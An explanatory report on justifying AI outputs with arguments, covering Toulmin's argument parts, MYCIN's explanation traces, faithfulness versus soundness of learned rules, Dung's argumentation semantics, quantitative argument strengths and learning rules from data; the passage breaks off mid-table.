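# Justifying AI outputs with arguments, and whether the justification can be verified when the rules are learned from data

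## What is an argument-based justification, and what has to be checked in it?

A program that diagnoses an infection or turns down a loan application can return an argument with its answer. An argument consists of premises, a conclusion, and an inference rule, which is a general statement that allows the step from the premises to the conclusion, for instance from "the patient is seven years old" to "do not prescribe tetracycline". An argument offered as a reason to accept an output is a justification of that output. Longer justifications form an argument tree, in which the conclusion of one argument is a premise of the next, and objections are attached to the premises or steps in dispute.

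Programs of this kind go back to the expert systems of the 1970s, which applied rules that human specialists had supplied. A user who doubted an answer could read the rule and argue with the specialist. Most AI systems now learn from data instead, so the rule behind an output may be one that no one wrote down. In a neural network, it may exist only as an effect of millions of numerical weights. Whether anyone can still verify the justification depends on which part of it is in doubt.

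### The parts of an argument

The usual names for the parts of an argument come from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's *The Uses of Argument* (1958). *The Toulmin Argument Model in Artificial Intelligence* (Verheij, 2009) goes through Toulmin's best-known example. A speaker claims that Harry is a British subject. Asked for support, the speaker gives a datum, that Harry was born in Bermuda. The listener then asks how the datum leads to the claim. The speaker must answer with a general statement rather than more facts about Harry, namely that a man born in Bermuda will generally be a British subject. Toulmin called this statement the warrant, and it is the argument's inference rule. If the listener doubts the warrant, the speaker must supply its backing, which here is the law on the nationality of people born in British colonies.

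Toulmin's remaining two parts, the qualifier and the rebuttals, deal with exceptions. The warrant holds only "generally", so the claim is qualified with "presumably". The rebuttals are circumstances in which the warrant would not apply, such as Harry's parents having been aliens or Harry having since become an American. Such a rule is defeasible, meaning that it holds by default but gives way to exceptions.

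Logic textbooks count both the datum and the warrant as premises, but they are worth separating because they need different evidence. Harry's birth certificate settles the datum, that he was born in Bermuda. The warrant is about everybody born in Bermuda, so no document about Harry could settle it.

The backing for a warrant varies by field. Toulmin compared three warrants, which let a speaker infer that a given whale is a mammal, that someone from Bermuda is British, and that someone from Saudi Arabia is Muslim. A system of classification backs the first, statute backs the second, and statistics back the third. A rule that a program induces from data has statistical backing in any field. A program that learned from thousands of old passport files might well arrive at the warrant about Bermuda, but its backing would be the pattern in those files. If Parliament changed the law, the program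 would keep applying the old rule until it had processed enough new files.

Toulmin also distinguished using a warrant from establishing one, which he compared, following Gilbert Ryle, to the difference between travelling on a railway and building it. He linked using warrants to deduction and establishing them to induction. Justifying a single output uses warrants, and checking how they were used, however carefully, does not check whether they were well established.

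### How MYCIN displayed its reasoning

MYCIN was an expert system that a Stanford group built in the 1970s to advise physicians on infectious diseases. It started from a goal, such as identifying an organism, and tried the rules that could achieve it. If a rule's premise was not yet settled, settling it became a new goal, and if no rule helped, the program asked the physician. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a session in which MYCIN asks whether a patient caught the infection in hospital. If the physician answers no, the reasoning forms the tree below. The numbers are certainty factors, which express how strongly the rule supports its conclusion, up to a maximum of 1.

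- The organism is one of the enterobacteriaceae that match it on the properties the rule lists (Rule 003, 0.9)
  - The blood culture came from a sterile source
  - The organism belongs to the enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria (Rule 037, 0.8)
    - Its gram stain, a laboratory dye test, is negative (the physician's answer to question 11)
    - It is rod-shaped
    - It can live with or without oxygen (Rule 027, 0.8)
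    - The patient did not catch it in hospital (the physician's answer to question 15)

The physician could move through the tree with two commands, WHY and HOW. Typing WHY in response to the question about the hospital displayed Rule 037 in English, with the premises already established and the one still open. Typing WHY again moved up a level, to Rule 003. HOW moved down the tree, displaying Rule 027 for the organism's tolerance of oxygen and "You said so" for the gram stain. The commands grew out of a debugging instruction Edward Shortliffe had added, which printed the current rule in the programming language LISP. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, the group saw that an English version would give physicians a partial justification.

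Such a trace was faithful by construction because the explanation commands read from the program's record of every rule it tried, whether the rule succeeded, and if not, why it failed. The rule on the screen was a translation of the rule that had run. But in Scott and colleagues' system, programmers wrote what they knew about the rule interpreter into the explanation routines by hand, rather than having the program read the interpreter's code. A careless change to the interpreter could therefore have left the program giving an outdated explanation of why it tried a rule, even when it displayed the right rule.

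MYCIN's rules came from experts, and the system's builders assumed they were medically valid. When William Clancey tried to use the rules to teach medical students, he found that much of the reasoning behind them was missing. For example, one rule bars tetracycline for patients under eight because the drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, but the rule base doesn't include that explanation. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* reports that when Clancey's group asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, they very often couldn't. Years later, Clancey wrote that his printout of the rules, which he had labelled "What Mycin Knows", should have been called "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know."

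A rule can be good even if the reason for it is missing or false. Medical students used to learn that bacteria eat glucose, which helped them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Biologists have since discredited the explanation, but low glucose is still a sign of the disease. *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues, 2020) says that AI explanations still lack, among other things, the rationale behind each inferential step, and that working with symbols is hardly enough to make modern reasoning systems explainable.

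### Four things to check

Suppose a physician distrusts the diagnosis at the top of the tree. The laboratory may have misread the gram stain. The program may have fired Rule 037 for a patient who did catch the infection in hospital. Rule 037 may be a poor rule. Or the tree on the screen may not be what produced the diagnosis. A checker therefore has four things to establish:

1. The premises are true.
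2. Each step applies its rule correctly: the case meets the rule's conditions, and the conclusion is the one that the rule gives.
3. The rule is reliable: when its premises are true, its conclusion is true in the world often enough for the purpose.
4. The system used this argument to reach its output. This is faithfulness.

A counter-argument can still defeat an argument that passes all four checks, because the argument's rules are defeasible. Formal methods can determine which arguments to accept.

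With MYCIN, a physician mainly had to check whether the premises were true and the rules reliable. How much learning changes this depends on whether the learned rule is explicit. A learning program can produce an explicit rule by going through past patients and printing out a rule much like Rule 037, which an interpreter then runs just as MYCIN ran its own. A neural network trained on the same patients uses its weights to turn test results into a diagnosis without printing out a rule, so any rule in its justification is a hypothesis about the network.

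| What must hold | Written rule | Explicit learned rule | Rule implicit in weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| True premises | Look at the case | Look at the case | Look at the case, once someone has put the inputs into words |
| Correct steps | Reread or rerun the step | Reread or rerun the step | Easy for the rule as stated, which may not be the network's |
| Reliable rule | Ask the expert, or cite a statute or a mechanism | Hard: the backing is data, and the test is new cases | Hard, and someone must first state the rule |
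| Argument in use | Read the interpreter's record | Read the interpreter's record | Hard: the network keeps no record in terms of rules |

Rotolo and Sartor (2023) describe the same divide in *Argumentation and explanation in the law*. A knowledge-based system can build its justification from the inferences that led to the outcome. For an opaque learned system, someone has to construct a separate argument that mimics the system.

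### True of the world and true of the model

Once the rule is a hypothesis about a network, the question "is this rule right?" has two meanings. The rule may be reliable, which is a fact about the world. Or it may be sound for the model, meaning that the model predicts everything the rule derives, on every possible input. (The converse property, that the rules derive everything the model predicts, is completeness.)

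One of MYCIN's rules applies only if the patient is over 17 and an alcoholic. The age condition keeps the program from asking a pointless question about alcoholism in younger patients. It also means that, for this rule, no patient of 17 or under counts as an alcoholic. "Patients of 17 or under are not alcoholics" is therefore true of how the program applies the rule, whatever data anyone enters. It is only mostly true of the world, and Clancey remarks that such assumptions should carry a certainty factor. The reverse can happen with another piece of MYCIN's common sense, that a male patient is not pregnant. This rule is about as reliable as a rule about the world can be, but a network trained on hospital records full of typing errors might predict pregnancy for a man with some odd combination of test results. A single such input is enough to make the rule unsound for the network.

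Measuring reliability requires real cases with known outcomes, and a few exceptions matter little. Checking soundness requires no outcomes, but it must cover every input the model could receive, including inputs that no hospital will ever see. Even written rules can be hard to compare with real outcomes. According to Clancey, the certainty factors in MYCIN's causal rules generally combine probability with a judgement of how much it matters to consider a diagnosis when choosing treatment, so a factor of 0.4 does not mean that four in ten cases will turn out that way.

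Fidelity is a commonly used property that is weaker than soundness. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes it as how accurately an explanation that can itself make decisions, such as a list of rules, reproduces the original model's decisions. A fidelity of 99 per cent on a set of test inputs is useful to know, but it does not establish soundness. Sometimes the explanation matches the model only locally. The explanation program LIME, for example, fits a simple linear model to a complex one near a single case. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) points out that the weights LIME gives to income and debt for Steve, who did not get his loan, would be different for Stacey, because a straight line can touch a curve at one point but cannot follow it everywhere.

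Even full soundness does not establish faithfulness. Two programs can both sort numbers into even and odd, one by looking at the last digit and the other by dividing by two. A rule about last digits is sound for both programs but describes how only one of them works. Jacovi and Goldberg find that many tests of faithfulness assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. This cannot be literally true, because the two programs make the same predictions by different reasoning.

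### Justification, explanation and the convincing rationale

An explanation of an output describes what led the system to it, whereas a justification gives reasons to accept it. Vassiliades, Bassiliades and Patkos list the two as separate aims in *Argumentation and Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. In MYCIN, one printout served as both, which may be why people still confuse them.

Legal theory, as Rotolo and Sartor set it out, has long distinguished the process by which a judge reaches a decision, including hunches and wrong turns, from the reasons the judge then gives in public. A causal explanation of a ruling might cite the judge's politics or a bribe, but neither would appear in the justification.

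Babic and colleagues separate explanation from justification further, drawing on the distinction between motivating reasons, which move someone to act, and normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. In their example, John gives blood because he may have a blood-borne disease and the donation service will test him for it. His motive explains his action but does not justify it, since he could have gone to his doctor without putting anyone at risk. Their algorithmic example is a transparent and otherwise fair rule for allocating organs that cuts a patient's chances by a tenth for driving a red sports car. The explanation of this rule is complete and faithful but provides no justification. They conclude that a reliable model with a good normative justification deserves trust even if nobody can explain it, much as an appeals court reviews the reasons a trial judge gave rather than the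 judge's psychology.

For a single output, an argument seems to support the conclusion if its premises are true, its steps are correct and its rule is reliable, wherever the argument came from. But an argument that the system did not use gives us no reason to expect equally good arguments for its other outputs. Requiring the model to be reliable partly solves this problem, but its record on past cases is weak evidence when new cases look different.

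An argument the system did not use also undermines contestability, the possibility of changing an output by challenging a premise, a rule or a link in its justification. For example, a patient might receive an argument that has her age as a premise, then prove that the hospital recorded her age wrongly. If the system never used that argument, the correction may not change the output. Babic and colleagues grant in a footnote that even for an appeals court, evidence that the trial judge took a bribe would be relevant.

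A rationale is the text or structure that a system gives as its reasons. It is faithful to the degree that it describes what produced the output, and plausible to the degree that it convinces a reader. Neither property makes it a correct argument. In a definition quoted in *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), Camburu warns against confusing faithfulness with a correct argument for solving the task, since such an argument has nothing to do with how the model decides. Faithfulness matters, but readers are badly placed to detect it. Jacovi and Goldberg think that a plausible but unfaithful rationale may be the worst case of all. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a rationale that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning.

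Measuring whether people do better with the rationale than without it also doesn't show whether the rationale reflects how the model decided. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words in the input when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon do better because sensible-looking highlights accompany correct answers, even though the highlights have no connection with how the model decided. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) therefore treats utility, or how much an explanation helps people with their task, as separate from plausibility and faithfulness.

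People cannot be asked to judge whether a rationale is faithful to the model's reasoning, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the rationale. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement. They also hold that when designers call a model inherently interpretable, that claim has to be verified. The remaining option is to experiment on the model, for example by deleting the words that a rationale marks as decisive and checking whether the answer changes. They do not expect any method to pass such tests on every input, because a rationale approximates the model's reasoning and so loses information. They propose measuring the degree of faithfulness, for a given model and task or for a neighbourhood of similar inputs, and deciding how much the intended use requires.

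## How does a system decide which arguments stand?

An argument with true premises and correct steps can still lose to an objection, and the objection can lose to a reply. *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (1995), by the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung, gave the standard method for working out which arguments survive such an exchange. Dung took his principle from an old saying, "The one who has the last word laughs best". In his example, two people whose countries are at war are arguing. One complains that his government cannot negotiate with a government that does not recognise it, and the other replies that the refusal is mutual. Neither has won until the first adds that the other's government is a terrorist one, which would justify refusing to recognise it. If the exchange stops there, the first speaker wins under Dung's method, whether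 or not his last remark is true.

### Attacks and extensions

Dung's abstract argumentation framework consists of a set of arguments and a list of which argument attacks which. It leaves out the content of the arguments. Suppose a hospital program is considering tetracycline for a child, under the rule that bars the drug for patients under eight, and has four arguments:

- A: Prescribe tetracycline, because it works against this organism.
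- B: Do not prescribe it, because the patient is seven.
- C: The patient is not seven, because her father gave her age as nine.
- D: Nine is not her age, because her father was answering a question about her sister.

B attacks A, C attacks B, and D attacks C.

A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks any member. A set defends an argument if its members attack everything that attacks that argument. A conflict-free set that defends all its members is admissible. {B, D} is admissible, whereas {A, C} is conflict-free but not admissible because neither A nor C attacks D.

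The most cautious way to choose among admissible sets is the grounded extension. The program starts with the empty set and repeatedly replaces it with the set of all arguments that it defends, until nothing changes:

1. The empty set defends only arguments that have no attackers. D is the only one, so the set becomes {D}.
2. {D} defends D. It also defends B, because D attacks C, which is B's only attacker. The set becomes {B, D}.
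3. {B, D} defends B and D and nothing more. Defending A would take an attack on B, and only C attacks B. The set stays the same, so the program stops.

The grounded extension is {B, D}, and the child does not get tetracycline. In Dung's notation, F(S) is the set of arguments that S defends. The grounded extension is the least fixed point of F, which is the smallest set S for which F(S) = S. With finitely many arguments, the procedure always stops because the set can only grow.

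Now suppose the father insists he was talking about the patient, so C also attacks D. Every argument now has an attacker, so the empty set defends nothing and the grounded extension is empty. The framework still has two preferred extensions, which are admissible sets that no larger admissible set contains. They are {B, D}, in which the child is seven and goes without the drug, and {A, C}, in which she is nine and gets it. Researchers call the simplest case of this the Nixon diamond: Nixon is a pacifist because he is a Quaker, and he is not a pacifist because he is a Republican.

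A stable extension must meet the stricter condition of being conflict-free and attacking every argument outside it. {B, D} and {A, C} both qualify, but some frameworks have no stable extension. For example, if three arguments attack one another in a circle, the only admissible set is the empty one, which attacks nothing. Dung disputed the view, held by many researchers, that the lack of a stable extension is a sign of a bug in the knowledge base. The counterexample was a love triangle in which each of three people most wants to marry the next. No marriage among them would last, even though the description of their feelings is correct.

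Somebody therefore has to choose a semantics, which is the rule for picking extensions. Dung proved that the choice makes no difference when a framework contains no endless chain of attacks, such as a loop. The framework then has exactly one extension, which is grounded, preferred and stable. The first version of the tetracycline case meets this condition, but the second does not.

When a framework has several extensions, a sceptical reasoner accepts only the arguments in all of them, and a credulous reasoner accepts any argument in at least one. *Minimality, necessity and sufficiency for argumentation and explanation* (Borg and Bex, 2024) gives a framework of six arguments with four preferred extensions, where a credulous reasoner can accept any of the six and a sceptical reasoner can accept none. A credulous hospital program could justify giving the child tetracycline and could equally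 justify withholding it. A physician would need to know which kind of acceptance the program used before relying on its justification.

### Building arguments from rules

Dung's method takes the arguments and attacks as given. In structured argumentation, a program builds them from rules. The main case in this report is assumption-based argumentation, whose frameworks consist of rules, assumptions, and a contrary for each assumption. An argument is a tree of rules that leads from assumptions to a conclusion. It attacks another argument if its conclusion is the contrary of an assumption the other uses.

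*A tutorial on assumption-based argumentation* (Toni, 2014) applies this to a well-known puzzle about birds. One rule is that a bird flies if it is normal. "Normal" is an assumption, and its contrary is "does not fly". Given that Joe is a bird, the program concludes that Joe flies. Another rule is that penguins do not fly. Tweety is a penguin, so this rule yields "does not fly", the contrary of the assumption that Tweety is normal, and the argument that Tweety flies fails. If somebody then adds that Joe is a penguin too, the program no longer concludes that Joe flies. This cannot happen in classical logic, where adding a premise never removes a conclusion.

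Čyras, Fan and colleagues, in *Assumption-Based Argumentation*, work through a real insurance document, the 2016 breakdown policy of Nationwide, a British building society. Mary, an account holder, is travelling in a friend's car when it breaks down. In plain English, the rules for her case are:

- The policy covers Mary if she is an account holder, she is travelling in the car, the car is private, and no exclusion applies.
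- An exclusion applies if the car is not registered to her and no exception applies.
- An exception applies if she was in the car when it broke down.

The assumptions are "no exclusion applies" and "no exception applies", and their contraries are "an exclusion applies" and "an exception applies". The program treats everything else about Mary as fact. It can build an argument for cover by assuming that no exclusion applies. The car is not registered to her, so the program can also build an argument that an exclusion applies, by assuming that no exception applies. But Mary was in the car, so the third rule lets the program conclude that an exception applies, which attacks that second assumption.

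In assumption-based argumentation, an argument can be attacked only through its assumptions. The argument for the exception uses none, so nothing can attack it. This gives whoever writes the framework a good deal of power over which arguments can be attacked. Suppose Nationwide had a witness who saw Mary standing at a bus stop when the car broke down. Nationwide couldn't use the testimony to attack the argument until somebody changed "Mary was in the car" from a fact to an assumption.

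ASPIC+, another framework for structured argumentation, allows more kinds of attack. It separates strict rules, whose premises guarantee the conclusion, from defeasible ones. Toulmin's rule about people born in Bermuda is defeasible, and an opponent could attack the argument that Harry is British in three places:

- the premise, by showing that the birth certificate is a forgery;
- the conclusion, by arguing from other evidence that Harry is not British;
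- the step between them, by establishing one of Toulmin's rebuttals, such as that Harry's parents were aliens.

ASPIC+ also uses explicit preferences to settle conflicts. If two arguments reach opposite conclusions and one rests on a newer statute than the other, a preference for newer statutes can make the attack from the argument based on the older statute fail. In assumption-based argumentation, exceptions and preferences written into the rules can have much the same effect. In either framework, someone has to supply the preferences.

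### The dispute tree as an explanation

If Mary asks why the policy covers her, the answer "Because the claim belongs to the grounded extension" is correct but useless. Borg and Bex point out that it only spells out the definition of acceptance, and that an extension may contain arguments irrelevant to the claim. A dispute tree leaves those arguments out.

The tree records a debate between an imaginary proponent and an imaginary opponent. The proponent's argument for the claim goes at the top. Below each of the proponent's arguments come all the arguments that attack it, as the opponent's moves. Below each of the opponent's arguments comes exactly one reply that attacks it. Mary's tree has three arguments:

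- **Proponent:** The policy covers Mary, who is an account holder travelling in a private car, assuming that no exclusion applies.
  - **Opponent:** An exclusion applies, because the car is not registered to her, assuming that no exception applies.
    - **Proponent:** An exception applies, because she was in the car when it broke down.

The opponent has no further move. If no argument appears on both sides of a dispute tree, the proponent's arguments form an admissible set. If the tree is also finite, they belong to the grounded extension. Mary's tree meets both conditions. In the version of the tetracycline case where C and D attack each other, a tree for prescribing the drug would run A, B, C, D, C, D and so on forever. The proponent can defend the prescription because no argument appears on both sides, but the tree does not meet the second condition.

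Every argument the proponent makes in a dispute tree is either the claim itself or part of its defence. If Mary held three other accounts with Nationwide, they would not appear. MYCIN's tree of rules showed what supported a diagnosis, whereas a dispute tree also shows which objections were raised and how the proponent answered them.

A program can find such a tree while deciding the claim. Dung, Kowalski and Toni (2005) describe procedures that start with the assumptions behind one argument for the claim and add assumptions until every attack has a counter-attack. Later versions, which Čyras and colleagues illustrate with Mary's case, also return the structure of the dispute. The tree is then faithful by construction, as MYCIN's trace was. But if a neural network had decided Mary's claim and somebody had built the framework afterwards, the tree would be faithful only to the framework.

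Borg and Bex distinguish reasons that are sufficient for rejecting a claim from reasons that are necessary for rejecting it. If two accepted arguments each attack a claim, either is sufficient to reject it and neither is necessary. An insurer could truthfully give a customer only one of two such reasons for refusing cover. The customer might then spend a month disproving that reason and still have no cover because of the other.

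### Arguments with strengths

In Dung's frameworks, an argument is either in an extension or out of it, and attack is the only relation between arguments. Many decisions depend on reasons of different weights, including reasons in favour. Rago's *A Little of That Human Touch* traces how researchers extended the frameworks to handle such reasons. They added a support relation. User studies found that people distinguish support from defence, which means attacking an attacker. Researchers also gave each argument a starting strength, which might come from votes on social media or the tone of film reviews.

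The result is a quantitative bipolar framework. It consists of arguments, the attacks and supports between them, and a base score between 0 and 1 for each argument, which is its strength before the others affect it. A gradual semantics is a method for turning base scores into final strengths. If the graph has no loops, a program can start with the arguments that nothing attacks or supports, whose final strengths are their base scores, and work along the edges to the claim.

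One gradual semantics is DF-QuAD, whose formulas appear in *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2025). For an argument with base score b, attackers of strength a₁, a₂ and so on, and supporters of strength s₁, s₂ and so on, the program first computes an aggregate:

aggregate = (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)… − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…

If there are no attackers, or no supporters, the corresponding product is 1. The aggregate then moves the base score up or down:

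- If the aggregate is zero or positive, strength = b + (1 − b) × aggregate.
- If the aggregate is negative, strength = b + b × aggregate.

A positive aggregate moves the result from b part of the way to 1, and a negative one moves it part of the way to 0.

For example, the claim that a bank should grant a loan might have a base score of 0.5. A steady income supports it at 0.8, while a large debt attacks it at 0.5 and a recent change of job attacks it at 0.4. Multiplying one minus each attacker's strength gives 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, and the same calculation for the supporter gives 0.2. The aggregate is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, so the claim's strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55. Without the weaker attacker, the aggregate is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, and the strength rises to 0.65. If the bank lends at 0.6 and above, it refuses this loan because of the change of job.

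Removing other arguments gives the following strengths:

| Arguments that count | Aggregate | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Income, debt and job change | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| Income and debt | 0.3 | 0.65 |
| Income and job change | 0.4 | 0.70 |
| Income only | 0.8 | 0.90 |
| Debt and job change | −0.7 | 0.15 |

An explanation that lists the effect of each reason separately can mislead even when every number in it is correct. The job change lowers the strength by 0.10 and the debt lowers it by 0.15, but removing both raises it by 0.35, not 0.25, because each attacker does less damage when the other is already there. *Set Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation and their Principles* (Naudot, Brännström and colleagues, 2026) gives an example under a different semantics in which two arguments each lowered the strength of a claim when measured one at a time, but together raised it.

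The choice of semantics can also change the result. The quadratic energy semantics, which Yin and colleagues describe alongside DF-QuAD, adds the strengths of the supporters and subtracts those of the attackers. For the loan this gives 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1, and the final strength is about 0.495. The same reasons with the same scores therefore count slightly for the loan under DF-QuAD and slightly against it under quadratic energy. Facts about the applicant can't determine which result is right. When the graph contains loops, the calculation may never converge, which leaves the strength undefined.

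Yin and colleagues add a weight to each edge to represent how relevant one argument is to another. A film recommender might take its base scores from reviews and its edge weights from a user's tastes. Their algorithm changes the weights so that a chosen argument ends up with a desired strength, and it did this effectively on artificial graphs. Someone who thinks a recommender overrates the cast could use it to correct the result. But a lender could also use it to find weights that produce a refusal it already wanted, and the graph would then appear to justify the refusal.

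A quantitative framework is not necessarily easy to understand. Some neural networks fit the definition, with neurons as arguments, biases as base scores and connections as weighted attacks and supports, but calling a neuron an argument does not explain what it represents.

### What acceptance proves

Acceptance proves that a claim is defensible under the chosen semantics, given the rules, assumptions and attacks. In a quantitative framework, the claim's strength also depends on the scores. Anyone with the same framework can check the result by rerunning the calculation. Acceptance does not prove that the premises are true, that the rules are reliable or that no objection was left out.

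One missing attack is enough to reverse the result in the tetracycline case. Suppose the program has all four arguments, including the father's explanation that he meant the sister, but nobody has recorded that D attacks C. C and D then have no attackers, so both enter the grounded extension at the first step. C defends A against B, so A enters at the second step. The program prescribes tetracycline to a seven-year-old even though it has calculated the extension correctly.

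A bad rule can do the same. One of the tutorial's examples concerns a murder suspect whose DNA was at the scene. The suspect is innocent by default, and the DNA attacks that assumption, as long as the evidence is reliable. The officer who collected it is a known racist, and one rule classes evidence collected by a racist as unreliable. The program therefore concludes that the suspect is innocent. Without that rule, it would conclude that the suspect is the killer.

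There is good reason to suspect such evidence, but the rule as written has no exceptions. Even if a video showed the officer sealing the sample properly in front of witnesses, the program would keep rejecting the DNA until somebody rewrote the rule, because the argument that the evidence is unreliable contains no assumption for the video to attack.

These mistakes do not show in a dispute tree. If the programmer had forgotten the exception in Mary's policy, the opponent's argument would have had no reply, and the program would have refused her claim with a short and orderly explanation. Mary could still have found the mistake by reading the policy. If a program had learned the rules from past claims, or a language model had written the framework, there might be no document to check against.

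## How are rules learned from cases, and how far can data vouch for them?

When a program learns explicit rules from past cases, anyone can read the rules and check the steps that use them. It is harder to find out whether the rules are reliable, because only the cases support them.

### Mining rules and their exceptions

Association-rule mining searches a table of records for things that tend to occur together. *XARF*, by Sanches, Possebom and Aylon, uses a toy table of ten records, each showing whether it was sunny, whether it was windy, whether someone had a sore knee, and whether the day's activity was surfing or fishing. One rule their program mined is "if it is windy and the knee is good, then surfing". Suppose four records have wind and a good knee, and three of those four are surfing days. The rule's support is the share of all records in which the premises and the conclusion hold,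 here 0.3. Its confidence is the share of records matching the premises in which the conclusion also holds, here 0.75.

The standard mining program, Apriori, discards rules whose support is below a chosen minimum, which also shortens the search. If sun and wind occur together too rarely to meet the minimum, then sun, wind and a sore knee can't meet it either, so the program doesn't count how often all three occur together.

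A mined rule becomes an argument when a case satisfies its premises, and two such arguments can conflict. The method in *Explainable AI through the Learning of Arguments* (Bei, Pomerenke and colleagues, 2022) keeps a narrower rule only if it is an exception to a broader one. Given "birds fly", it would drop "small birds fly", which adds nothing, and keep "penguins do not fly". It then looks for exceptions to the exceptions, down to a set depth.

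In *A Global Model-Agnostic XAI method*, Vilone and Longo use the data to weight the attacks between conflicting rules. Suppose two rules with opposite conclusions cover the same 50 cases, of which 30 fit one conclusion and 20 fit the other. The rules' attacks on each other then have weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and with a threshold of 0.55, only the stronger attack counts. But they were explaining neural networks, so the 30 and 20 count the network's classifications, not the true outcomes. If the network misclassifies most of the shared cases, the wrong rule wins. Their frameworks usually needed fewer rules than a decision tree but did worse on some other measures, including fidelity to the network.

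Adding argumentation need not reduce accuracy much. Rizzo, Verda and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Integration of Data-Driven Rule Generation and Computational Argumentation*, took rules from a commercial rule learner and settled conflicts between them either by a weighted vote or by argumentation. The two methods gave comparable results.

Sanches and colleagues use mined rules to explain other models' predictions. Their procedure scores each argument by how well it matches the case and the model's prediction, and gives zero to any argument that mentions a different class. For a sunny, windy day with a good knee, all seven models they tried predicted surfing, and the best explanation was the rule about wind and a good knee. They note that if a model had predicted fishing for the same day, the explanation would have come from other arguments, such as "if fishing, then sun". That rule goes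 from the activity to the weather, so it gives no reason to expect fishing. Because the procedure can find an explanation for either prediction, finding one doesn't test the model's prediction.

### Growing a framework from examples

Learning can also start from an existing assumption-based framework. The program receives this framework as background knowledge, along with positive and negative examples. It then adds rules and assumptions until the framework accepts all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. *Learning Brave Assumption-Based Argumentation Frameworks via ASP* (De Angelis, Proietti and Toni, 2024) illustrates this with a version of the Nixon diamond involving five people, here called Ann, Ben, Carl, Dora and Ed.

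Ann and Ben are both Quakers and Republicans. Carl is a Democrat, Dora is a Republican, and Ed is a Quaker whose party nobody recorded. The background knowledge includes the rule that a Quaker is a pacifist if he or she is a normal Quaker, which is an assumption. The positive examples are that Ann, Carl and Ed are pacifists, and the negative ones are that Ben and Dora are. The program proceeds as follows:

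1. It memorises the fewest facts that make the examples come out right: Ben is an abnormal Quaker, and Carl is a pacifist.
2. It replaces the names with properties: Republicans are abnormal Quakers, and Democrats are pacifists. Ann is a Republican too, so the framework no longer accepts that she is a pacifist.
3. It makes the first of these rules defeasible by adding an assumption: Republicans are abnormal Quakers if they are normal Republicans. It memorises Ann as an exception.
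4. It generalises the exception in turn: Quakers are not normal Republicans. This would exempt Ben as well, so it adds one more condition, that they are normal Quakers.

The finished rules contain no names and fit all five examples. But the framework's facts about Ann and Ben are the same, so any argument that Ann is a pacifist works equally well for Ben. The framework has several stable extensions, in which Ann, Ben, both or neither may be pacifists. The program counts the examples as learned because it reasons credulously, which requires only one suitable extension. De Angelis and colleagues point out that sceptical reasoning would fail here. Nothing in the data explains why Ann and Ben differ, so rearranging the rules could not supply a reason.

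De Angelis and colleagues prove that whenever their program succeeds, its output fits the examples. On an autism data set with 189 positive and 515 negative examples, it found a framework in 23 seconds, while the rival program ILASP had not finished after 15 minutes. Both the proof and the timing concern examples the program already had, so neither establishes how well the rules work on new people.

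### Past cases as arguments

Case-based argumentation uses no general rules about the subject. Each past case is an argument for its own outcome, and a default argument supports the outcome assumed when nothing is known. A case attacks any less specific case that has a different outcome. The new case attacks every past case that is irrelevant to it, typically because the past case has a feature that the new one lacks. The program then computes the grounded extension, and the new case gets the default outcome if the default argument is in it.

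Suppose a bank grants loans by default and has two past cases:

- Case 1: limited credit history. Refused.
- Case 2: limited credit history, with a guarantor. Granted.

A new applicant has a limited credit history, a guarantor and a part-time job. Case 1 attacks the default, but case 2 attacks case 1 and nothing attacks case 2, so the default survives and the applicant gets the loan. Now suppose the bank finds a third case in its files, in which it refused an applicant with all three features. Case 3 attacks case 2, so case 1 defeats the default and the bank refuses the loan.

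*Cautious Monotonicity in Case-Based Reasoning with Abstract Argumentation* (2020) gives a similar example, in which one added case reverses the prediction by limiting where an earlier case applies. If a clerk had entered the outcome of case 3 wrongly, the applicant would have been denied the loan because of that one mistake. In rule mining, by contrast, one bad record among hundreds barely changes a rule's confidence.

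This kind of justification is easy to challenge, since the applicant can look at case 3 and argue that it was different. But it still contains a general rule that new cases should turn out like the most specific relevant past cases. Its reliability depends on which features the bank recorded and on what makes a case relevant. Someone has to decide both, or a program has to learn them. *Technical Report on the Learning of Case Relevance in Case-Based Reasoning* (2023) takes the features from the splits of a decision tree and applies the method to eligibility for a welfare benefit. *Object-Centric Case-Based Reasoning via Argumentation* (2025) works on images, where a neural network first has to pick out the objects. If the network mistakes one object for another, the argument starts from a false premise.

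### Rules that a language model proposes

All these methods need cases already described in a fixed vocabulary, but a language model can propose rules in ordinary words. In *Large Language Models can Learn Rules*, Zhu, Xue and colleagues (2023) built the Hypotheses-to-Theories method around this ability. They had found that when GPT-4 reasoned step by step, false rules accounted for 65 per cent of its errors on a test about family relationships and 81 per cent in base-16 arithmetic.

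The method has two stages. In the induction stage, the model answers training questions whose answers are known and states a rule at each step, such as what to call a son's sister. The program counts how many answers used each rule and how many of those were correct. A rule used in 40 answers, 30 of them correct, has a confidence of 0.75. Rules that recur often enough and have high enough confidence go into a library. In the deduction stage, the model receives the library with each new question and instructions to take its rules from there.

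The filter never tests a rule by itself, so a true rule's confidence falls when the model uses it alongside false ones, and a false rule's confidence rises when the answer is right anyway. Some rules are also only sometimes true. Zhu and colleagues note that a grandmother's daughter may be one's mother or aunt.

With step-by-step prompting, GPT-4's results were:

| Task | Without the library | With the library |
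|---|---|---|
| Family relationships | 50.6% | 64.3% |
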